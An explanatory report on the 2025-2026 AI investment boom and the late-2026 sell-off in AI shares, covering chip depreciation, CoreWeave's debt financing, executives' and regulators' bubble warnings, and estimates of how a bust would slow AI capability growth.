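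### How long an AI chip lasts

Capital spending reduces a company's reported profit gradually. Accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years the company expects to use it, and call each year's portion depreciation. A longer expected life means higher reported profit in the early years.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation. He wrote on X that they assumed their chips and servers would last much longer than the two or three years between new generations of Nvidia products. He estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

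Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and earns $30 billion a year from them after paying for electricity and staff. The chips have no resale value at the end.

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation each year | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Reported profit each year | $13.3 billion | Loss of $3.3 billion |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | $50 billion | Nothing |

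If the company chooses six years but the chips become useless after three, it has to write off the remaining $50 billion. It would have reported $40 billion of profit over those three years, so in total it has lost $10 billion. It would have reported the same total loss with a three-year life from the start, but shareholders would have found out sooner.

Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. At the same proportion, the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 would include about $475 billion of such equipment. Depreciation would be about $79 billion a year over six years, or $158 billion a year over three. This estimate is rough because Amazon also builds warehouses and a server contains parts that age more slowly than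 its AI chips.

Nvidia replied to Burry's criticism in a memo to financial analysts. It argued that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable to run. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without earning a good return. An old chip uses more electricity than a newer one for the same work, so its owner may have to rent it out cheaply to compete.

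The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. At about the same time, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Both decisions could be honest, because the companies use their servers differently, but they show how much the accounting rules leave to judgement.

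How long chips stay useful depends partly on whether there is a bust. When computing power is scarce, customers will rent even old chips, so a six-year life looks reasonable. If developers cut their orders, the oldest and least efficient chips would probably go idle first and have shorter useful lives than the accounts assumed. Most chips bought in 2025 will not be three years old until 2028, so Burry's claim remains unproven. Free cash flow avoids the problem because it subtracts the money when the company spends it, and by that measure the four companies' finances clearly worsened in 2026.

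### What executives conceded in 2025

Several of the people responsible for this spending publicly agreed that investors had gone too far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important development in a very long time, according to The Verge. He compared the mood with the dot-com boom, when people had become overexcited about something real. He thought some investors would lose a phenomenal amount of money but the economy as a whole would gain. He also said OpenAI expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

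Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said at Italian Tech Week in October that AI was in an "industrial bubble". He meant that investors were funding good and bad ideas alike, but that society would keep the useful inventions after many of the companies had failed. His example was the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which ruined many investors but still produced valuable drugs. Bezos considered such bubbles much less harmful than a banking bubble, which leaves nothing useful behind.

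Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told the BBC in November that the AI boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including his own, would be immune if it ended. He too compared it to the internet boom.

None of the three announced plans to spend less. They argued that AI would be valuable even if investors were paying too much for it, which is also an argument for continuing to build. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made that argument explicitly on the podcast Access in September. He accepted that a collapse was possible, but said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be better than being late to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. An executive who thinks this way could keep spending even while believing there is a bubble.

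Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more critical of other companies. At a New York Times conference in December 2025, he said some were taking unwise risks by committing to huge purchases of computing power before they knew how much revenue they would have. Because data centres take so long to build, a developer risks being unable to serve its customers if it orders too few and going bankrupt if it orders too many. Amodei did not name the companies, and he had an interest in presenting Anthropic as more prudent.

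The concessions deserve some weight because the speakers had private information and stood to lose money if investors became nervous. But the speakers were mostly talking about other people's investments, so the concessions are good evidence that insiders saw careless funding in the market and weaker evidence that the speakers' own companies were overvalued.

### The Bank of England and the IMF

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It noted that US share prices were, on some measures, close to their levels at the peak of the dot-com boom, and that the five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, the highest concentration in 50 years. It said AI companies in particular faced risks from disappointing progress or adoption and from shortages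 of power, data or materials.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in the same week that share prices were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier, and that a sharp fall could slow global growth.

The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that a bust was possible but less likely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were not funding the boom with debt. Shareholders would lose money, but banks would not necessarily fail. By December 2025 the Bank of England was more concerned. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with outside finance, mostly debt, covering around half.

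Neither institution said a crash was certain or gave a date for one. Their job is to prepare for unlikely but damaging events, so a warning can be sensible even if no crash follows. For the same reason, the fall in share prices a year later does not by itself prove they had judged the prices correctly.

### The case against a bubble

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea of a bubble when he presented the company's results in November 2025. He argued that three changes were driving demand at once. Companies were moving ordinary computing work, such as processing large amounts of data, from general-purpose chips to Nvidia's faster ones. They were also replacing older machine-learning systems, including those that choose which adverts people see, with generative AI. And they were starting to use robots, as well as AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision.

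The first two changes matter because they do not depend on a new AI product succeeding. If Meta sells more advertising because a better model chooses the adverts, the chips pay for themselves even if nobody buys a chatbot subscription. On this view, comparing capital spending only with the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out much of the return. Huang has an interest in the argument, since Nvidia sells the chips, but parts of it have independent support. City AM's *Big Tech results* reports that Meta's revenue rose by 33% in the first quarter of 2026, although the company does not publish how much of that growth came from AI.

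The cloud companies' revenue is easier to connect to AI. In the same quarter, sales rose by 63% at Google Cloud, 40% at Microsoft's Azure and 28% at Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft's AI products reached an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Unlike many dot-com start-ups, these companies were highly profitable before the boom, and they could survive a large loss.

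Huang also said in November 2025 that the graphics chips that cloud companies rent out were "sold out". Supply still seemed limited a year later, when late deliveries forced Microsoft to lower its spending plan. AI data centres that open in 2026 usually have tenants waiting, an important difference from the telecom boom, which left cable unused.

But full data centres, like scarce memory chips, don't prove that customers can keep paying. Google Cloud's backlog, work customers have ordered but not yet received, nearly doubled in one quarter of 2026 to more than $460 billion. A backlog becomes revenue only if the customers can pay. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's computing backlog, according to an analyst quoted by CNA, and OpenAI still makes large operating losses. If investors stopped funding AI developers, some of the demand that fills data centres would disappear.

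### How the 2025 predictions fared

Sceptics were most clearly wrong about Anthropic. In October 2025 the company's base case for 2026 was annualised revenue of $20 billion, and its most ambitious target was $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). By the end of October 2026 its annualised revenue had reached three times the higher figure.

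OpenAI's costs gave a stronger reason for doubt. In November 2025 the technology critic Ed Zitron published what he said were internal documents about OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* (2025) reports that the documents put the cost of running OpenAI's models at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025, while the payments implied revenue of at least $4.33 billion. Neither company confirmed the documents, and OpenAI's true revenue was probably higher. Zitron suggested that running costs might always rise with revenue and exceed it.

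That has not happened at Anthropic. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329% in the first nine months of 2026, while revenue rose by about 1,200%. Those percentages imply that this spending fell from roughly 170% of revenue to less than 60%. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, so Zitron could still be right about OpenAI, but his conclusion does not hold for large language models in general.

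Huang's prediction of strong demand held up through the third quarter of 2026. Gourinchas's reassurance that debt was not financing the boom became outdated within months, as hyperscalers used up their spare cash and borrowed more. The Bank of England's concern about borrowing proved more accurate. Strong demand and heavier borrowing are compatible, because a company can have more customers than it can serve and still need loans to build for them.

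In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027, two years earlier than its internal documents had once projected (The Daily Upside, *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, which kept the company on course for that figure, but then stalled. If annualized revenue is $50 billion at the start of 2027 and grows steadily, it will have to reach about $150 billion by December for OpenAI to book $100 billion over the year.

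## The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted mostly towards technology companies, closed at a record 27,599.79 on 6 October 2026. On 4 December it closed 12.4% lower, at 24,186.78. Shares in many AI companies fell much further, and some had been falling since the summer.

### From the record to the fall of 4 December

The record depended on a fairly small number of large companies. On 6 October, 182 Nasdaq shares fell to their lowest price in a year and only 61 rose to their highest, according to *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026), a Reuters market report in The Straits Times. Chip shares had already peaked in June.

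In mid-October the bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave dropped sharply, and investors began to sell shares in companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that by 5 November CoreWeave and a competitor, Nebius, had each lost at least half its value since the Nasdaq's record high.

The selling spread after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising to tighten the rules for AI and slow the construction of data centres. The hyperscalers' shares held up on the first day of selling but fell with the rest on 5 November. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, was down 5.9% early that afternoon, and technology shares ended the day about 5.5% lower. AMD lost as much as 15% and Nvidia 9%.

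CoreWeave's quarterly results brought a short recovery on 11 November. Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and Nvidia-backed CoreWeave lost about 7% the next day. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's article *The AI boom had a really bad week* (KIOS). Investors had hoped Anthropic's stock market debut would lift the market. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day but lost more than 8% on the Friday.

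Nvidia's shares soared on Monday 23 November, when Huang returned as chief executive, but the rally lasted one day. On Tuesday Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price for the first time. On Wednesday they traded as low as $73.85, and the company's market value dipped below $1 trillion, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. The Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October record that day. Investors call a fall of that size a bear market, though many count it only if the index closes that far down.

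Shares then recovered part of their losses. By 3 December the Nasdaq Composite was about 10% below its record. It fell 2.4% on 4 December, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Nvidia fell 7.8% and CoreWeave 12.2%, according to *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. Even so, more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell. Anthropic's shares briefly reached their highest price since the company's debut, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%*.

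The size of the sell-off therefore depends heavily on what one measures.

| Index or company | Measured from | Measured on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Record close of 6 October | 4 December | 6.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | Record close of 6 October | 4 December | 12.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | Record close of 6 October | 25 November, briefly | 20% |
| Alphabet | Middle of 2026 | 25 November | About 35% |
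| Broadcom | High for 2026 | 25 November | 41% |
| Philadelphia index of chip shares | June record | 25 November | More than 43% |
| CoreWeave | May high | 20 November | 70% |

Most of the November figures come from a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) and describe prices near their lowest point. The chip index had risen steeply earlier in the year, so some of its fall only reversed those gains.

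### How funding tightened for the neoclouds

CoreWeave borrows to buy chips before customers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft start paying to rent them. In April and June 2026 it sold bonds paying 9.6% to 9.8% a year. By 13 October their yields had reached 15%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a new buyer pays less for the same interest and repayment. The company's bonds due in 2032 had dropped from 100 cents on the dollar to 75.

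That week the average yield on junk bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit ratings, was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). This was the highest in 18 months, but lenders wanted over six percentage points more from CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's shares and bonds were both falling on 14 October, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The shares fell another 48% by 20 November. Protos credits bond traders with foreseeing this collapse, but shareholders could see much the same danger, since the shares were already falling with the bonds.

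Insurance against default also became expensive. Investors buy it through credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to pay its debts. Traders quote the yearly price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Five-year cover on CoreWeave rose above 1,289 basis points on 5 November, while Oracle's cost about 298 and Nvidia's 139, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, a summary of a CNBC report. At CoreWeave's price, insuring $10 million of its debt would have cost nearly $1.3 million a year.

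In mid-October the insurance cost 1,130 basis points, or 11.3% of the debt per year. As a rough estimate, if lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a default risk of about 19% a year (11.3 divided by 60), or a little over 60% across five years. Protos gives a similar figure. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing the risk. Users of Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance that CoreWeave would go bankrupt by 2029 at 28%, although that covers a shorter period.

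CoreWeave's accounts show why lenders were nervous. In the third quarter of 2026 it had operating income of $207 million and net interest costs of $846 million. Over the first nine months of the year it spent $23.6 billion on long-lived assets, but its operations brought in only $5.6 billion, so it had to find $18 billion elsewhere. It still raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year by $2 billion, to $37 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. If the plan and the accounts count spending in the same way, CoreWeave planned to spend at least $13 billion more in the final quarter, and it had about $4 billion in cash.

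CoreWeave announced its move away from unsecured bonds, which have no collateral, with these results on 10 November. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that chief executive Michael Intrator expected most of its 2027 funding to come from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Customers had already provided $9 billion in prepayments and deposits, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave CEO Cancels Stock-Sale Plan*.

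CoreWeave still planned to finance most of the remaining construction with loans tied to particular customer contracts. At the start of December it offered lenders a six-year, $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. A separate entity borrows against the chips and repays the lenders from Meta's payments. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, which let CoreWeave lower the cost of the loan, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, an article on a German investment website. The same article put the yield on the company's unsecured 2031 bonds at 16.17% on 1 December, 11.28 percentage points above US government bonds.

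Lenders had much more confidence in Meta's ability to pay than in CoreWeave's, so this kind of loan is most useful for capacity that a financially strong customer has already ordered. Intrator said that investment-grade and enterprise customers accounted for more than 75% of CoreWeave's committed capital spending through 2027. But CoreWeave also has contracts worth about $22 billion with OpenAI, which makes large losses. The new loans may also leave the owners of CoreWeave's older bonds worse off, because if the company fails, the new lenders will have the first claim on some of its newest chips and safest income.

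CoreWeave had enough customers to raise its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Intrator said that qualified demand through the end of 2027 was ten times the company's available capacity. But Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, calculated that CoreWeave earned only 2% to 3% before tax on the money invested in it. If its new data centres earn no more than that, CoreWeave will lose money on them even if it borrows at 7%. Chanos's figure may understate what they will earn, because a fast-growing company always has some money invested in buildings and chips that do not yet bring in rent.

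Shares in two other neoclouds, Applied Digital and IREN, each fell more than 14% on 5 November. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale.

### Why investors sold

Many analysts blamed higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate in September for the first time in more than three years. Higher rates make loans more expensive and distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 now at 5% interest, but only $56 at 6%. AI companies are sensitive to this because investors expect much of their profit to come later.

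A further rise in long-term rates can't explain why AI shares fell between 5 October and 25 November, because rates were lower at the end of that period than at the start. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.31% on 5 October, when the Nasdaq closed at a record, according to RTTNews' *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Jumps To New Record Closing High* (2026). By 25 November, near the bottom of the sell-off, the yield had fallen to 4.82%. This fall doesn't prove that rates were harmless, because frightened investors were buying government bonds, which pushed the yield down. Investors may also have reacted late to rates that had been high for weeks.

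Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG told the Financial Times that higher rates were undermining confidence in the financing behind AI's expansion, and he called Huang's return a sideshow. Differences in companies' borrowing costs support his view. At the start of December, bonds due in 2035 yielded 8.67% for Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, and 6.44% for Broadcom. The cost of insuring against default reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave on 25 November.

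Debt can't explain the whole fall either, since Nvidia's shares fell heavily while its bonds yielded only 5.61%. But Nvidia sells to customers who borrow, and if they can't raise money, its sales will suffer even if its own finances are strong.

The election also raised fears that states or Congress would limit new data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. Goldman Sachs thought moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US capacity. Both are estimates of the projects that limits could affect, not predictions that those projects would fail. Intrator said the election had not delayed any of CoreWeave's plans, though he had an interest in reassuring investors.

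The falls of 4 and 5 November are good evidence that investors took the threat seriously. Companies that supply power equipment and electricity, including GE Vernova and Constellation Energy, fell too, as one would expect if fewer data centres were going to open. But CoreWeave's bonds had collapsed three weeks earlier. Investors also sold the neoclouds even though limits on new construction should make existing data centres more valuable by leaving customers with fewer alternatives. They probably sold because the neoclouds need rapid growth to carry their debts.

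There were doubts about revenue near the beginning of the fall and at the end. The Financial Times published its lower figure for OpenAI's run rate two days after the Nasdaq's record. On 4 December, after news that the figure had stopped growing, Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle and CoreWeave both depend on OpenAI as a customer, so the pattern fits doubts about OpenAI in particular. Anthropic rose during trading that day, which makes it less likely that investors had lost faith in demand for AI altogether.

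Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because the company had problems of its own. The drop on 4 December also followed a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and senators had questioned Huang the day before about chips that may have reached China. Huang's resignation probably deepened the fall in mid-November, but if his absence had been the main problem, the shares would have recovered for longer after he returned.

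Nobody records why each investor sells, so any explanation of a single day's prices is partly a guess. Debt is the explanation that best fits the whole period. It was the first thing to worry investors in October, and it makes the other problems more dangerous. A company that has to keep borrowing may not be able to wait out a delayed data centre or a disappointing quarter, as a company with plenty of cash can.

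### Whether it was a bust

Investors who did not consider the fall a bust pointed to profits. When the Nasdaq reached its record, analysts expected technology companies in the S&P 500 to report third-quarter earnings 66.5% higher than a year earlier. Many companies' results and forecasts remained strong as their shares fell. Nvidia reported strong results in the same week that the Nasdaq lost 10%. Dell raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, but its shares dropped 5.7% on 25 November. Another server maker, HPE, raised its revenue forecast and its shares fell 16.3%.

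A company's share price can fall without its business getting worse, because investors may pay less for each dollar of expected profit. In October 2025, the typical AI company traded at 31 times expected profits. If its share price fell by 12.4% and its expected profits stayed the same, it would trade at about 27 times.

Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NPR that large, established companies such as Meta and Apple were driving the AI boom, and that he did not expect them to go out of business as many dot-com companies had. But he expected no quick recovery in share prices like those that followed earlier sell-offs, and thought AI could stay out of favour through 2027.

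Strong results are weaker evidence than they seem, because customers placed and financed many of the underlying orders before the sell-off. If credit became scarce in November, a server maker might not report lower sales until well into 2027. Analysts' forecasts also usually cover only the next year or two, whereas a share price depends on profits much further in the future. Investors could reasonably have become more worried about profits in 2030 without changing their expectations for 2027.

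A bust also requires that the fall last and that companies find it harder to raise money. Two months is too short to judge whether the fall will last. Only some companies found it harder to raise money. CoreWeave could no longer sell unsecured bonds at a price it would accept, so the neoclouds came closest to a bust of their own. Large companies could still borrow. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of AI-related bonds sold between 29 October and about 6 November, and expected hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of debt in 2027, compared with $296 billion so far in 2026. Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to grow by 31% in 2027 and then shrink by 23% in 2028. Both banks made these forecasts before the worst falls of November.

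Anthropic completed its share sale in the middle of the sell-off. OpenAI had more difficulty and lowered the sum it was seeking from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its proposed valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Mint.

By 4 December no hyperscaler had announced a cut in capital spending because of the sell-off. Microsoft's small reduction in October had a different cause. No large developer, hyperscaler or listed neocloud had reported a default or filed for bankruptcy, although investors who bought CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at less than 80 cents on the dollar clearly thought a default was possible.

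## The view that a bust would slow dangerous progress

Some people who worry about AI risk would welcome a bust. They argue that frontier developers have improved their models largely by using far more computing power each year, and that only a growing supply of outside money has made this possible. If the money ran short, AI would improve more slowly, and safety researchers and governments would have more time to prepare for systems that could do severe harm.

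### Why frontier progress depends on investors

Until about 2020, a developer could rent enough chips for a frontier model almost immediately and for less than $30 million, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing had reached about $13 billion a year by mid-2025, roughly double that of a year earlier. A very large data centre costs $10 billion to $30 billion and takes two to three years to build. Investors can't know in advance whether the next generation of models will earn back such sums, so Epoch AI expects them to invest in stages, checking the returns on each before funding the next. In a bust, many would refuse to fund the next stage.

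*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside investment still pays for most of what AI developers spend, so their budgets follow investors' expectations more closely than current revenue. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it was close to covering its operating costs by late 2026. But a company that only breaks even still needs new money if it wants several times as much computing power the next year.

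### Todd's estimate

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave an early estimate of the delay in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024). He wrote that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought such a fall was quite possible. Nvidia's shares had dropped by at least half in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and he calculated from option prices that they had about a 15% chance of doing so again within a year.

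Todd gave two reasons for the delay. A crash would leave less capital for AI, so start-ups without revenue might fail to raise money and close. It might also show that investors had become less confident that businesses would soon put AI to use. Only the first reason is an effect of a crash. The second is evidence about Todd's original date, which could have been wrong even if share prices had never fallen. He didn't say how much of the couple of years came from each reason or publish a calculation, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

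A reader of Todd's newsletter argued that a bust could slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress relies on exponential growth in both investment and the number of researchers. By contrast, the reader said, a shortage of capital would hardly have held back the iPhone, since Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it.

Todd agreed that AI progress would slow a lot if investment in computing fell sharply and stayed low. He replied that shares could crash without such a fall, because hyperscalers earn steady revenue from other businesses. But he admitted that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the post, before capital spending grew much larger relative to revenue and came to rely more on debt. The reader no longer expected lower investment and weaker models to drive each other down, because companies had already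 paid for much of the coming growth in computing power.

By 4 December, the 2026 sell-off had halved the share prices of only some AI companies, such as CoreWeave, and had not led any hyperscaler to cut capital spending, so Todd's first reason had barely begun to apply.

### How long a year's progress would take

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and it allows a rougher but more open calculation than Todd's. An algorithm becomes twice as efficient when it reaches the same result with half the computing power, so doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Some economists use the term differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, it means the amount of research AI systems can do on the available chips.

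Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both factors. Rahman and Owen of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Also in 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

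Now suppose that a bust cuts growth in training compute to twofold a year, while algorithms go on improving threefold. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. The time it needs to grow 15-fold is the number of years, t, for which 6ᵗ = 15. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln 15 / ln 6 = 2.71 / 1.79 ≈ 1.51 years

or about 18 months. If training compute stops growing altogether, only the threefold gain from algorithms remains:

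t = ln 15 / ln 3 = 2.71 / 1.10 ≈ 2.46 years

or about 30 months. Even a complete halt in the growth of computing power would therefore leave AI improving at about two fifths of its earlier pace, as long as algorithms kept improving as before.

The figure for algorithms is the less certain of the two. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that include 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training frontier models and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four- to eightfold, depending on the method and the models used for comparison, and one of its confidence intervals runs from no gain to tenfold.

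| Yearly gain from algorithms | A year's progress if compute growth falls from 5x to 2x | A year's progress if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 19 months | 33 months |
| 3x | 18 months | 30 months |
| 10x | 16 months | 20 months |

A bust would slow AI progress less if algorithms improve quickly on their own. The range of estimates is narrow when computing power still doubles every year, so uncertainty about algorithms matters most in a severe bust.

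All these figures compare a bust with fivefold growth, which might have ended anyway. Developers kept up that pace partly by devoting a growing share of their chips to training. OpenAI's total stock of computing power was growing only about 2.2-fold a year in 2025, and Epoch AI thought developers could continue fivefold growth in training for only another year or two. It also estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. With these delays, a developer would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster in about 2035, rather than around 2030 at the old pace.

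A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a LessWrong post, also expected a slowdown without a bust. The commenter predicted the largest training systems would draw 2 gigawatts in 2028, instead of the 5 implied by the 2022 to 2026 trend, and would reach 5 around 2030. In another LessWrong discussion, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, a commenter thought only large improvements in AI would bring in enough money to stay on the trend.

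The world's total AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If training compute would otherwise have grown at the same rate, a bust that cut that growth to twofold a year would stretch a year's progress to about 15 months. The bust would then cause only part of the slowdown observed afterward.

### Why algorithms might slow down too

The worked example assumes that a bust would not slow algorithmic progress, but researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. They test ideas by training models, most of which are never released. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of released models. If a bust left OpenAI with fewer chips than it had planned, its researchers would have to try fewer ideas or test them on smaller models.

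Small tests can miss the best ideas, because an idea's advantage can grow with computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of neural network. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated these results to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that moving from the LSTM to an early transformer had made training about 350 times as efficient at that scale.

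They also removed newer improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and found that most made little difference. They estimate that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes become more valuable at larger scale. If this pattern continues, a developer whose computing power stops growing will get less benefit from new algorithms, and may overlook some because they seem unimpressive in small tests.

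The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also left out innovations made after 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more computing power each year. In a bust, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that get more out of the chips they already own.

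More researchers, human or artificial, might also make up for the missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how far they could, with two models that produced opposite results. In the first, research labour was a good substitute for computing power. In the second, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with frontier AI models, extra labour was almost useless without extra chips. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

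### Forecasts for a slowdown in computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI models' abilities. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

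In their model, a longer time horizon comes from growth in effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that use computing power. More formally, algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computing power spent on experiments. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when researchers have more of it, and β describes how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. After a few months of adjustment, algorithms in this model grow at λ/β times the growth rate of computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments and for training grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion to both. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

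Under the model, the worked example is considerably worse for AI developers. Growth rates are compared by their logarithms, so a fall from fivefold to twofold growth in computing power cuts the rate to ln 2 / ln 5, or 43% of what it was. A year's progress would then take about 28 months, compared with 18 if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, and the time horizon would double about every 16 months. If computing power stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too.

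To check one part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used much the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in close to a straight line, and ten times as much compute made it about 2.8 times as long.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers have to make more of the progress toward them at the slower pace.

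OpenAI projected a gradual slowdown while it kept growing. A bust could come sooner and be more severe, which would lengthen the delays. But if time horizons grow faster than the old trend until growth in computing power slows, AI will have passed more of the milestones by then, and the delays will be shorter.

The researchers tested some of their assumptions. When they included human researchers as a separate input, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, almost as much as before. A bust would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%. The largest Llama and Qwen models also performed slightly worse than a straight-line trend predicted. When the researchers accounted for this, the estimated delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven, so the estimate is very sensitive to a slight bend in data from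 only two model families.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, makes the milder prediction that limits on computing power will slow the trend "somewhat", because developers will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They seem less likely to do this in a bust, when they would have less money for researchers as well as chips.

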